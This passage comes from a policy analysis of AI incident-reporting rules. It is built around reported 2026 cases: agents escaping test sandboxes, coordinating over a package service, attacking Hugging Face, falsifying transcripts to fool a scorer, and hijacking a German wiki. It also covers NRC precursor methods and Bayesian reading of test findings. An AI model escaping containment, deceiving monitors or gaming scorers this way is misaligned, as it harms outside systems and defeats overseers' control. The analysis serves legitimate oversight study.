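Researchers could also plant a fault in a model and see whether the developer's staff find it. This would measure s, the chance that a test detects a fault that is there. Anthropic's research suggests that this is practical. The company deliberately trained a model in 80 environments where it could cheat, and in simulations the model broke out of its test environment and attacked other systems. If a developer's testers found such faults in 8 of 10 disguised models before the law and 5 of 10 after it, that would be direct but statistically weak evidence of deterrence.

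To detect less complete record-keeping, the researchers would read a random sample of raw transcripts and check how many of the problems in them appear in the developer's written findings. They would also count runs, staff hours and cancelled tests.

With only a few leading developers, an average could depend heavily on one of them. The state could strengthen the evidence by phasing in the reporting duty, for example covering sabotage tests in the first year and cybersecurity tests in the second. If each set of tests weakened only when its own findings became reportable, coincidence would be a much less likely explanation.

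The researchers would have to promise not to pass individual findings to the authority, because otherwise the study would itself give developers a reason to test less. Their presence might still encourage developers to test more thoroughly than usual, which would hide some of the deterrent effect. The researchers should also record what follows each official report, such as an inquiry, a delayed release or a leak. If testing declined only at companies that had experienced such a consequence, the state could try to keep the reporting duty and change how officials use the reports.

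## What warnings are lost when test findings are not reported?

If a law requires reports only after serious harm, an authority will rarely learn anything new from them, because deaths and billion-dollar losses become public anyway. Test findings can arrive earlier, while the developer can still fix the model. But the same behaviour can be strong evidence of danger in one test and weak evidence in another. Published findings pointed towards the break-ins of summer 2026, but the behaviour became more serious than those findings indicated, and testers did not always act on them.

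### What reports of harm leave out

Arnold and Llerena argue that if developers report only massive damage or loss of life, the government and the public will learn nothing from the reports that they don't already know. They would require developers to report whatever is most likely to change an authority's view of the risks, such as unexpected behaviour, signs of advanced skill in biology or hacking, and security failures. They also find SB 53's provision on deception circular, because often nobody can tell whether deception meets the condition about catastrophic risk without more information, which the report is supposed to provide.

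Their first claim is slightly too strong, because a report filed after a fatal accident could still explain which safeguard had failed, which journalists might not know. But the explanation would come after people had died, and an authority that hears only about catastrophes might wait years for its first report.

### How nuclear regulators grade harmless events

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects nuclear plants, faced a similar difficulty, because serious reactor accidents are too rare for it to learn much from them. In 1978 an expert review group recommended that it study "precursors", events that could have been the first steps towards an accident. In 1979, the year an accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania damaged a reactor's core, the NRC set up its Accident Sequence Precursor programme to find and rank the events most likely to have led to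 severe core damage if other things had also gone wrong.

Nuclear plant operators must report certain events to the NRC. According to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024), a contractor checks each report against a list of criteria, such as the failure of a safety system, and screens out about 85%. For events that need a detailed analysis, analysts adapt a computer model of the plant and calculate how close the event came to core damage. If something disrupted the reactor's operation, such as a loss of outside power, they calculate the probability that core damage would follow. If equipment was merely out of order, they calculate how much the probability of core damage rose while it was unavailable. An event generally counts as a precursor if the probability or increase is at least one in a million, and as a significant precursor if it is at least one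 in a thousand.

Suppose a monthly test shows that a plant's backup pump has been broken for four weeks (the figures are invented). The plant had a 1% chance of needing the pump in that time. If it had, the other equipment and the operators would have failed to prevent core damage one time in 1,000. The fault therefore added 0.01 × 0.001, or one in 100,000, to the probability of core damage. That is ten times the threshold for a precursor, so the fault counts as one even though the plant never needed the pump.

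Several of the worst precursors in the NRC's records came from tests. In May 1974 operators at Turkey Point in Florida tried to start three emergency feedwater pumps, which help cool a reactor when the normal water supply fails, and none started. In December 1977 a test at Davis-Besse in Ohio showed both emergency feedwater pumps were out of order. The NRC estimates the probability of core damage at 3 in 100 for each finding.

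The NRC calculated these figures later because the programme did not yet exist, and the delay may have mattered. In September 1977, a relief valve at Davis-Besse opened nine times and then stuck open, an event the NRC now rates at one in a thousand. Eighteen months later, a relief valve also stuck open at Three Mile Island, and that time the core was damaged.

An AI authority could copy the NRC's sorting but not its calculations, because the NRC has a model of each plant that combines the failure rates of its parts, and nobody has anything similar for an AI model. A nuclear test also uses the actual pump, whereas a test like the mock accounting office only imitates the place where the model will work. Plants also have to test their safety equipment on a schedule, so the programme is poor evidence about whether reporting deters tests that a company is free to skip.

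### How much a single finding says

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability in the light of new evidence, shows why the details of a test matter. Let O mean that a model oversteps its instructions in live use, and F that a test finds it doing so. Then

P(O | F) = P(F | O) × P(O) ÷ [P(F | O) × P(O) + P(F | not O) × P(not O)].

Suppose, with invented figures, that before any test there is a 5% chance that a model oversteps its instructions in live use. A forceful test, like the accounting scenario with the email about replacement, shows the behaviour in 60% of the models that would overstep and in 20% of the others. After a finding, the probability is

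(0.6 × 0.05) ÷ (0.6 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.95) = 0.03 ÷ 0.22,

or about 14%. A gentler test shows the behaviour in 60% of the models that would overstep but in only 2% of the others. A finding then raises the probability to about 61%. The two developers could describe their findings in the same words, yet one finding would be more than four times as worrying as the other.

In practice, a gentler test would probably also miss more of the dangerous models. The table applies the rule to 10,000 models, of which 500 would overstep. It includes a third test that detects fewer of those 500.

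| Test (invented figures) | Findings among the 500 that would overstep | Findings among the other 9,500 | Probability after a finding | Probability after a clean result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forceful | 300 | 1,900 | 14% | 2.6% |
| Gentler | 300 | 190 | 61% | 2.1% |
| Gentler, and misses more | 150 | 95 | 61% | 3.6% |

Findings from the third test are as convincing as those from the second, but it misses 350 dangerous models instead of 200, and its clean results are the least reassuring of the three. If a reporting duty pushed developers from the forceful test to the third, the authority would therefore receive fewer false alarms but also fewer real warnings.

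Weak findings can also add up. A probability of 5% means odds of 1 to 19, and each finding from the forceful test triples the odds. Three findings from independent tests would raise them to 27 to 19, a probability of about 59%. The true figure would be lower, because real tests are rarely independent. A model that reacts to one far-fetched email will probably react to another.

Nobody knows the real rates, and the hardest to estimate is how often a forceful test flags a model that would behave well in live use. An authority could begin to estimate that rate if it collected test findings and later learned how the same models behaved. If it collected only reports of harm, it would not learn about the models that failed a test and then caused no harm.

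### Did published findings foreshadow the summer of 2026?

Some of the evidence was public months before. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, studied the agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between 16 February and 16 March 2026. An agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps by itself. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR concluded that agents inside these companies could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", in which they would run without human knowledge or permission, but could not make it very hard to stop. METR expected this to change considerably within months.

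METR also found that models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tasks. One model was supposed to update a web app but instead took a screenshot of a fake version. According to Secure AI Now's *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, METR documented 44 incidents in which agents went beyond their tasks, deceived their operators or both. In a June progress report, METR (2026) said it knew of no agent taking egregious actions to gain long-term power outside artificial scenarios.

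Later events fit that description well. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face to find the answers to a test, and Anthropic found no evidence that the Claude models that carried out other break-ins had goals beyond their assigned exercise.

There were also early containment failures. In April 2026 an early version of Anthropic's Mythos escaped from an isolated system after a researcher dared it to get out and send a message. It then went further than asked and found a way to reach the wider internet, KQED reports. OpenAI paused an unreleased model that had escaped its test environment and posted on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. But OpenAI did not disclose the escape until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face announced that it had been hacked, so the public got no early warning from the escape.

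Anthropic had described milder forms of the same behaviour in earlier system cards. Claude Mythos Preview, for example, had taken reckless actions such as searching a computer's running processes for users' credentials. Anthropic considers the break-ins more severe than anything in those system cards, but not a new kind of misalignment.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, saw similar behaviour in its own tests shortly afterwards. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. Between 25 and 28 July, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of these runs. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure its maintainer. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no resulting harm. AISI made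 the events public on 4 August, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

These counts don't reliably measure how often the models would misbehave elsewhere. A single agent took most of the actions in one sustained effort, and later agents found and used accounts it had left behind. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it could not solve the task within the rules, though agents also overstepped in runs without that mistake. AISI can't yet say when the agents understood their actions were real.

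Earlier findings therefore showed the kind of behaviour to expect but not how far it would go. They also show that a warning helps only if someone acts on it. On 21 July, four days before the first of AISI's 19 actions, OpenAI announced that its agents were behind the Hugging Face breach. AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk for earlier models and admits that it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved.

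A duty to report would have added little to the findings that were already public. It might have added more in the case of OpenAI's paused model, if a prompt report had led an authority to warn other testers. It could not have helped with a fourth break-in, by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 in January 2026, because Anthropic didn't discover it until August, after a first search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed it.

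### Would weak reports bury the useful ones?

The Frontier Model Forum warns that overly broad definitions would produce so many reports that authorities would struggle to find the important ones. The FDA's experience with uninformative reports from cancer trials shows that this can happen.

The nuclear programme shows that an authority can also keep the number of reports manageable. According to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025), operators filed 165 event reports in 2024. The first screening removed 141, and analysts found nine precursors among the remaining 24. They provisionally added a tenth after inspectors looked into a backup generator at the Waterford plant in Louisiana, which had failed a 24-hour test but had not been the subject of an event report. Of the 74 precursors between 2015 and 2024, two made up about 65% of the total risk. Most reports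 were of little value, but the NRC had to sort through them to find those two.

AI tests produce far more raw material than a nuclear plant does. When Anthropic widened its search for break-ins, it scanned about 481 million transcripts. The first stage flagged 9.2 million of them for a closer look, and the search found only the four incidents Anthropic already knew about. No authority could read 9.2 million transcripts, so developers would have to sort them first and report each kind of behaviour once, rather than every run. AISI's 19 actions, for instance, were examples of a few connected behaviours. Arnold and Llerena would also let regulators stop requiring reports of a type of event once they understand it well.

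The voluntary sharing that the Forum prefers cannot yet replace reports to an authority, because members share information only with each other and the Forum is still exploring how to share with governments. The scheme covers weaknesses, threats and dangerous capabilities, and a model's tendency to overstep its instructions does not fit well into any of these categories.

### Do staged conditions make a finding worthless?

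METR gave little weight to propensity benchmarks or synthetic demonstrations of misalignment in its assessment. When specialists discount staged results, an authority should hesitate to treat them as warnings. But METR's evidence of cheating came from agents attempting difficult tasks, not from scenarios written to tempt them. The case for hesitation is therefore much stronger for behaviour that testers set out to provoke than for misbehaviour they were not looking for.

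Anthropic's attempt to recreate the break-ins in a simulation shows how hard it is to interpret results from staged tests. Claude Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action, such as faking an identity or planting a malicious file, in 82% of runs. Two newer models did so in 31% and 33% of runs. Anthropic warns that these rates are probably too high, because the testing software is designed to provoke misbehaviour. In every harmful run, the model also correctly believed that the situation was fake in some way.

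Even if these models would behave well when they knew that people could get hurt, an authority can still learn from their behaviour in tests they recognise, because a model can mistake a real situation for a test. In the real break-in, Claude Mythos 5 also stated repeatedly that it was in a simulation, while 15 real systems installed its malicious software. When Anthropic replayed parts of the transcript with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model carried on, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

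AISI also argues that cheating on tests matters even when nothing suggests the model meant to deceive anyone. Cheating can make a model look more capable than it is, and it could mislead users in ordinary work where success is hard to check.

### What would a regulator learn that a system card leaves out?

Developers such as Anthropic already publish many findings in system cards, and an authority could learn a lot from them. But a system card describes a model that the company has decided to release. One of the models in Anthropic's break-ins was an internal research model, and the model that OpenAI paused was also unreleased. Anthropic now plans to publish findings about its models' behaviour outside its system cards as well, with set criteria for what it will report and when.

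A system card also may not show what the developer learned by comparing versions of a model. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5. The first was trained on tasks it could not complete legitimately and was rewarded only for accepting failure. The second did not receive this training and scored slightly worse on alignment tests. Anthropic chose the second version because the difference was within the usual variation between training runs and staff found that version much more usable. The company now calls leaving out the training a mistake that probably contributed to the model's unusual misalignment. An authority that had seen both sets of scores might well have agreed with the choice, but it could have asked for another test.

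Arnold and Llerena list questions that officials would need to ask about the Hugging Face breach, and most of them also apply to contained findings. Officials would want to know how hard the test environment was to escape, how much the instructions pressured the model and in what way, how the model differed from the version customers use, and whether the developer had seen anything similar before. The answers would help them judge whether a finding is more like the 14% or the 61% in the example. In the EU, the model report already provides some of this information, including random samples from each relevant evaluation, so a duty to report findings would add more in the United States.

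Independent evaluators can answer some of these questions, but they depend on the companies' cooperation. The four companies in METR's study gave it access to their best internal models and to confidential information. In return, any of them could withdraw without explanation before approving the use of that information, and they could remove confidential details from the published report. METR stands by its conclusions, but says it sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and avoided inviting comparisons between companies. A regulator with a legal right to the findings would have less need to stay on good terms with the companies. It could ask every developer about the same behaviour and find out whether a fault in one company's model had also appeared in another's.

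## Can developers classify real events as tests?

Developers can describe a real break-in as a test result, because many of the break-ins of 2026 began during tests. No public proof exists that any developer did so to avoid reporting one. In the known cases, companies mostly noticed or disclosed the event late. The laws are unclear about tests that end up on someone else's servers.

Reclassification means labelling an event with external effects as a test result or research finding, so that no report is due. Suppose the mock accounting office was connected to the internet by mistake, and the model used the connection to log in to a real supplier's computer and change an invoice. The developer could truthfully write either that its honesty test had produced a finding or that its model had broken into a supplier's system. If the law required a report only for the break-in, the developer would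 have a reason to call the event an honesty finding.

### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. It ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must exploit a given flaw in a program and retrieve a piece of data as proof. OpenAI switched off the filters that normally stop its models from hacking and put each agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment. The sandboxes could reach the internet only through an internal service that fetched software packages.

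Some of the tasks were impossible because of mistakes in the benchmark. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, went to OpenAI's offices to study what happened next. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), they describe how agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat and discovered that they could leave each other messages through the package service. About 1,200 agents used the resulting message board, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face. They ran their own code on the company's servers and spread through its internal systems over a weekend.

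OpenAI first explained the attack as an attempt by the agents to find the benchmark's solutions. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could trick it into passing them. The agents joined the attack even though they recognised that it was outside their task.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion, stopped it and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI says it learned of the problem only after that announcement, according to HSF Kramer's *When an AI agent escapes the sandbox* (2026). OpenAI publicly took responsibility on 21 July. European officials say it had already told them privately, according to Financial Express' *Europe’s stricter AI rules to kick in from August 2*.

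OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a longer account published on 26 August, attributes the breach mainly to a research model that the company used only internally. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a technical report OpenAI released the same day showed that the company had missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments.

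Within days, an OpenAI spokesperson called the attack "an unprecedented incident", according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). The company did not try to pass it off as an ordinary test result, but it had little chance of keeping the attack quiet because Hugging Face had already announced it. The case is more useful for showing whether the law would have required a less willing company to report the attack.

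### Was the breach reportable in California?

Nobody died or was injured, and the known financial losses were small, so SB 53's provisions on harm do not apply. The provision on deception could still apply, but only if all its conditions hold. Arnold and Llerena applied it to the breach in July and found it uncertain whether each condition was met. Evidence that came out in August makes some of the conditions easier to establish.

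The clearest change is in the evidence of deception. In July the public did not know whether the agents had tried to hide anything, and Arnold and Llerena noted that the agents might simply have used every available means to solve the task. Wijk and colleagues later analysed about 1,300 transcripts and found that in at least 96, agents had falsified the record to appear to run one command while actually running another. Although the cases the investigators saw were small trials, the technique was meant to deceive.

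It is less clear whom the agents were deceiving. Their stated aim was always to fool the benchmark's automated scorer, not people. OpenAI could argue that deceiving a scorer is not deceiving the developer. The state could reply that OpenAI used the scorer to learn what its models could do, so an agent that fooled the scorer would also fool OpenAI.

To qualify, the agents must also have used deception to subvert OpenAI's controls or monitoring. They got past the controls by exploiting software flaws to leave the sandbox, which is not obviously deception. They also falsified their transcripts, but they did so to get a better score, and a scorer is not obviously a form of monitoring. The state's best argument is that anyone investigating the agents' conduct relies on the same transcripts, so falsifying them weakens monitoring whatever the agents intended.

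KQED wrote that the law "expressly excludes" the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. But if "this behavior" in the exclusion means deceiving the developer, as the grammar suggests, the exclusion does not apply, because OpenAI designed its evaluation to measure hacking skill. Arnold and Llerena point out that OpenAI did not plan for, or try to provoke, an attack on a real company. KQED also described the law as covering only deaths, injuries and catastrophic harm, which omits the only provision that contains the exclusion.

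The last condition, that the deception demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk, is the hardest to meet. Arnold and Llerena reason that better hacking skills make an agent's actions potentially more serious, but so do most improvements in AI, and this breach fell far short of mass injury or a billion dollars of damage. The August findings somewhat strengthen the state's case, since hundreds of agents that coordinate an attack for days are more alarming than one agent that escapes. But the agents were running with reduced safeguards, and the wording gives no baseline for measuring an increase in risk.

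California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports, judged that no report was due. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director there, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the breach "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. A spokesperson added that SB 53 is not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. Neither of them said which condition for reporting the breach failed to meet. Snow spoke 16 days before the investigators published their evidence of falsified transcripts, so his office may not have considered it.

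| Reading | Conclusion | How well the wording supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Arnold and Llerena | Every condition is arguable, and it is unclear whether all of them hold | Best supported. The August evidence strengthens the case for deception but does not settle the question of catastrophic risk. |
| Office of Emergency Services | The breach did not meet the threshold | A defensible result, since one failed condition is enough, but the office has not explained it |
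| KQED | The law expressly excludes this kind of evaluation | Poorly supported. The evaluation tested hacking, not deception of OpenAI. |

The breach was therefore probably not reportable in California, mainly because of the condition on catastrophic risk. It would probably not have been reportable even if the Legislature had left out the evaluation exclusion. The case supports the reclassification argument less than it first appears to, because a developer doesn't need to relabel an event that the law would not have required it to report anyway.

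### Was it reportable in the EU?

Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the breach was reportable under the EU AI Act, although future incidents may not be. The Act's threshold for harm is much lower than California's, which helps their case.

The main obstacle is the exemption in Article 2(8) for work on models that are not yet on the market. *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, an analysis by the European policy think tank cep, applies it to the breach because the model was unreleased and the evaluation was internal. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but the breach may not count as such testing because OpenAI never meant to test its agents on the real Hugging Face. MLex (2026) reports that it is unclear how the provision applies when a model escapes a supposedly contained test and affects real systems.

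cep's argument is weaker for GPT-5.6 Sol, which took part in the attack alongside the unreleased model. If GPT-5.6 Sol was already on the EU market, OpenAI could not easily use the exemption for that model's share of the attack. A future breach by unreleased models alone would be harder to bring under the Act.

The Commission appears to favour interpreting the Act by an event's effects. One of its officials said that it would not apply the rules during testing, but that the Act would apply once a model left the test environment and affected the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, which quotes the official, predicts that this broad interpretation will lead to legal disputes. If that interpretation is upheld, a developer would gain nothing in the EU by calling such an event a test.

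The Commission is still gathering facts. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to developers of general-purpose models on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. By mid-October it had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about their incidents. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* reports that the Commission considered what the companies had volunteered insufficient but had not found a violation. The Commission was still questioning both companies in late November, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

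Data-protection law is much clearer on this point. Under British and EU rules, the duty to report a breach of personal data depends on what happened to the data. HSF Kramer, a law firm, explains that it does not matter whether a human carried out the attack. For the same reason, it makes no difference whether the attack started in a test.

### The German wiki

In May and June 2026, OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German-language wiki, wrote roughly 18,000 posts, and used the site to pass messages to one another. Outside researchers found the activity. OpenAI confirmed it on 5 September, but its leadership had known for weeks by then, according to Reuters reporting described in TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*.

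OpenAI called the episode a case of misalignment, meaning that its models had pursued something the company did not intend. It said industry standards for reporting such events were overdue and promised its own disclosure framework. Its position has some merit, because the agents stole nothing, nobody has shown any measurable harm, and existing reporting deadlines mostly depend on harm. TNW criticises how the company handled the case but agrees that unintended behaviour without concrete consequences has no obvious reporting deadline.

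Critics focus on the delay. The EU requires reports of serious incidents "without undue delay", and the wiki episode began in the spring. A lack of standards might explain why OpenAI was unsure which form to fill in, but it could still have told the public, as it did in July about Hugging Face.

The word "misalignment" also describes only the cause of the event. The effect was that OpenAI's agents used someone else's website without permission, which could make the event a security incident as well. The label matters because the EU Code of Practice, which OpenAI signed, sets a five-day reporting deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches but none for misalignment as such. A developer that accurately labels an event by its cause can therefore end up with no deadline.

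OpenAI eventually filed a report about the wiki with the Commission, but a Commission spokesperson would not say when. It is also unclear which duty the report was meant to satisfy. The date matters because a report filed before the researchers published would show that OpenAI treated the event as serious without outside scrutiny, whereas a later one may have been prompted by publicity.

The episode probably fell outside California's SB 53. The agents injured nobody, and posting messages on an abandoned website is weak evidence of a risk of mass death. As in the Hugging Face case, repealing the evaluation exclusion would probably not have led to a report.

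### Anthropic, Meta and Google

After OpenAI's disclosure in July, Anthropic searched for similar events and found that Claude models had broken into three organisations. According to Hardwareluxx, the models got in through weak passwords and systems that required no login, not through newly discovered software flaws. Anthropic announced these events as unauthorised access to real organisations, although the models were working on hacking exercises at the time and it could have described the events as odd results of those exercises. In this case the developer did not reclassify real events as tests, though keeping them secret would have been risky.

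KQED's July warning about other developers' silence proved justified. Meta has since disclosed that its agents gained unauthorised access to other organisations' live systems, according to Mission Local. By the end of September, Google had also confirmed containment failures, according to the law firm Fladgate's monthly *AI Round-Up* (2026).

Another case became public on 23 September, when the Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced that an OpenAI agent had gained unauthorised access in June to a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. A few days later, OpenAI disclosed incidents involving American federal agencies.

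| Event | When it happened | Who told the public first |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents take over a German wiki | May to June 2026 | Outside researchers; OpenAI confirmed it on 5 September |
| OpenAI agent enters an Australian Medicare statistics site | June 2026 | The Australian prime minister, on 23 September |
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | July 2026 | Hugging Face, on 16 July; OpenAI took responsibility on 21 July |
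| Claude models break into three organisations | April to July 2026 | Anthropic, on 30 July |

Outsiders spoke publicly first in three of these four cases. The table includes only events that somebody made public, so it can't show how often developers stay silent and no one else reveals the event.

The full number may be much larger. Fladgate cites an Axios report that OpenAI and Anthropic are investigating tens of thousands of security incidents in which agents went beyond what independent evaluators considered acceptable. Many of these may have stayed inside the companies' own systems, but with so many events to sort, even a small error rate matters. If a company has 20,000 events, 1% of them affected somebody outside, and its staff mislabel a tenth of those, 20 real intrusions would be accidentally filed as research.

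### Deliberate relabelling or honest uncertainty?

Proving deliberate reclassification would require evidence that a company's staff believed an event was reportable and changed its description to avoid the report. This evidence might be an internal message, or drafts in which staff first described the event as a breach and later as a finding. Nobody has published such evidence about the events of 2026. The closest parallel is still the power-plant managers whose advisers told them to call component replacements "routine maintenance".

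There is much better evidence that the law is unclear. A state agency, KQED's reporter, and Arnold and Llerena gave different accounts of how SB 53 applies to the Hugging Face breach. In Europe, Bastians and Herbosch disagree with cep, and a Commission official disagrees with lawyers who think the Act does not apply to models still in testing. A company lawyer who concluded in July that no report was due could have been sincere.

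OpenAI and Anthropic also told the Commission about their July disclosures before publishing them. A company that wanted to disguise a break-in as research probably wouldn't volunteer it to a regulator unless it expected the story to come out anyway. OpenAI had good reason to expect that, since Hugging Face had already announced the attack.

The wiki is the most suspicious case because OpenAI's leadership knew for weeks and said nothing in public. That is evidence of delay, but the company may have spent the time investigating, arguing about whether the event counted, or hoping nobody would notice. Only the last would be concealment, and even that would not show that OpenAI chose the word "misalignment" to escape a legal duty.

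Some of the failures occurred because developers did not notice problems. OpenAI missed warning signs before the Hugging Face breach, and Anthropic did not discover its own break-ins until it searched old records. A developer can't relabel an event as a test before noticing it, so stricter definitions would not have produced a report any sooner.

Still, honest uncertainty and self-interest can lead to the same decision. If a definition is vague, the company is the first to interpret it and has a reason to do so in its own favour. Its staff may sincerely believe that interpretation. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the California Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was unclear whether any company was complying with SB 53. She also said that none of the developers' models had met the law's thresholds when it passed. An absence of reports could therefore mean that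 nothing reportable had happened or that companies were interpreting the law in their own favour.

### How well do the checks work?

The words "designed to elicit this behavior" give some protection against relabelling real events as tests. They worked fairly well in the Hugging Face case because ExploitGym is a published benchmark, so anyone can read what it is supposed to measure. OpenAI could not plausibly have claimed afterwards that ExploitGym tested whether agents deceive their developer. The wording gives much less protection when a test is private, since the only record of its purpose may be the developer's own plan. A developer could also write every plan broadly, for example "to study unsafe behaviour of any kind", and then argue that the exclusion covers whatever happens.

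Penalties for false statements work best against plain lies. California's prohibition exempts statements made in good faith, so a company that called the Hugging Face breach an evaluation result could cite KQED's account of the law in its defence. It would be easier to penalise a company that invented a test after the event or denied that its agents had reached an outside system.

Once an investigation begins, the European Commission can fine developers for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers to formal requests for information, so a true but selective description is riskier in the EU. However, the Commission must first know enough to ask. Edwin Weijdema, a technology executive at the software company Veeam, expects more corrective orders than large fines in the first year. In Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026), he argues that an order to stop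 using a system could hurt a company more than a fine.

Whistleblowers can help expose real events relabelled as tests, because relabelling usually involves several people. Testers see the transcripts, security staff trace the intrusion and lawyers choose the wording. The AI Office now has an anonymous inbox for people with inside knowledge, including contractors, which lets officials ask follow-up questions without learning who the person is, but California's whistleblower protections don't cover contractors. Whistleblowers are more useful against deliberate relabelling than against honest mistakes, since an employee who shares the company's reading of the law would see nothing to report.

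Outside investigators supplied the best evidence about Hugging Face, but OpenAI decided what they could examine. Wijk and colleagues agreed with the company on seven questions, on topics including the models involved, their instructions, their reasoning and whether they hid their actions. The answers are directly relevant to whether the agents used deceptive techniques. Without them, the debate about SB 53 would still rely on OpenAI's own summary.

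Under the agreement, the investigators did not assess OpenAI's safeguards, the full extent of the intrusion, the quality of OpenAI's own investigation or whether the breach was part of a wider pattern. They covered only 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI has said that agents used unauthorised message boards in training from May and continued to compromise its systems after 13 July. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the policy group Encode AI, told Mission Local that it is still unclear what OpenAI knew and when. The answer could matter legally because SB 53's 15-day reporting deadline runs from the day a developer discovers an incident.

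OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, apart from a general description of the investigation's scope and terms. Wijk and colleagues say that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note it. They took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models to analyse the transcripts. OpenAI also invited them back twice and gave them more data when they pointed out gaps, which a company that wanted a superficial review would not do.

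The investigators nevertheless knew that a harsh report might discourage other developers from inviting outsiders in. They write that this affected some of their judgments during drafting and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions. A version of the deterrence argument therefore applies to investigations too, because access is voluntary. SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required yearly outside audits, so auditors would not have needed an invitation. Those audits would have covered a company's safety practices in general and might not have examined a particular breach.

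California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has announced an investigation into the Hugging Face breach. He may be able to obtain the internal messages that would show whether the reading of the law was sincere or just convenient. Members of Congress have also asked OpenAI for key records, with little success so far.

The most effective check in 2026 was a victim that noticed the attack. Hugging Face detected it within days, stopped it and told the public before OpenAI had connected the attack to its own test. The German wiki was dormant, and the agents kept posting there for two months.

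## Which reporting rules would preserve both testing and warning?

No single rule of the six below would keep developers testing, give authorities early warnings and prevent the relabelling of real events, but a combination could come fairly close. Under it, developers would quickly report anything their models did to outsiders, even during a test, and would describe what happened inside their tests in regular confidential summaries. California's SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice already contain parts of this approach. Its success would depend heavily on whether the authority had staff who could understand the summaries and keep them secret.

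### Report every external effect

The simplest rule requires a report whenever a model affects a person or system outside the test environment without permission, whatever the test was for. Data-protection law already works this way, and a European Commission official has interpreted the AI Act similarly.

OpenAI asked California for a narrower version in August 2026, becoming the first major developer to request changes to SB 53. Constantin reports that OpenAI wants the law to cover models still in training or evaluation, and to make developers monitor them for serious incidents. It defines these as "conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that Scott Wiener, the senator behind SB 53, says it was a mistake that the law did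 not cover the Hugging Face breach.

OpenAI's definition fits the Hugging Face breach well, but it would probably have excluded the German wiki case, where the agents wrote thousands of posts without stealing anything. The word "could" may also make the definition too broad. Read literally, the definition might cover a sealed exercise in which an agent shows that it can break into a company's systems, which is what hacking tests measure.

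A rule that required reports only of external effects would deter contained testing very little, because a test that stayed contained would produce no report, however badly the model behaved. The rule would mainly give developers a reason to contain their tests properly. They might also replace some tests with live internet access, like those AISI ran, with tests on a simulated internet, which models are more likely to recognise as fake.

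Relabelling would achieve little under this rule, since a break-in is reportable whatever the developer calls it. But developers would still dispute whether small effects count. In April 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to use only local files uploaded some to the public internet to share them, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* describes a model that, while looking up earnings figures, searched for exposed access keys to online services and used them without authorisation. A sensible threshold would be unauthorised access to, or use of, somebody else's system or data. That would cover the keys and the wiki but probably not the uploads.

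Such a rule might have produced a useful report in the summer of 2026. Someone on OpenAI's network began browsing the German wiki on 21 June, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). If OpenAI's staff understood by then what their agents had done, a 15-day deadline would have expired on 6 July, ten days before Hugging Face announced its breach. But the visits don't prove how much anyone understood, and OpenAI might have run its hacking test anyway.

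The rule's main weakness is that it misses every contained finding, even one in which a model switches off its monitoring in a simulated virus laboratory and lies about it.

### Report unexpected findings

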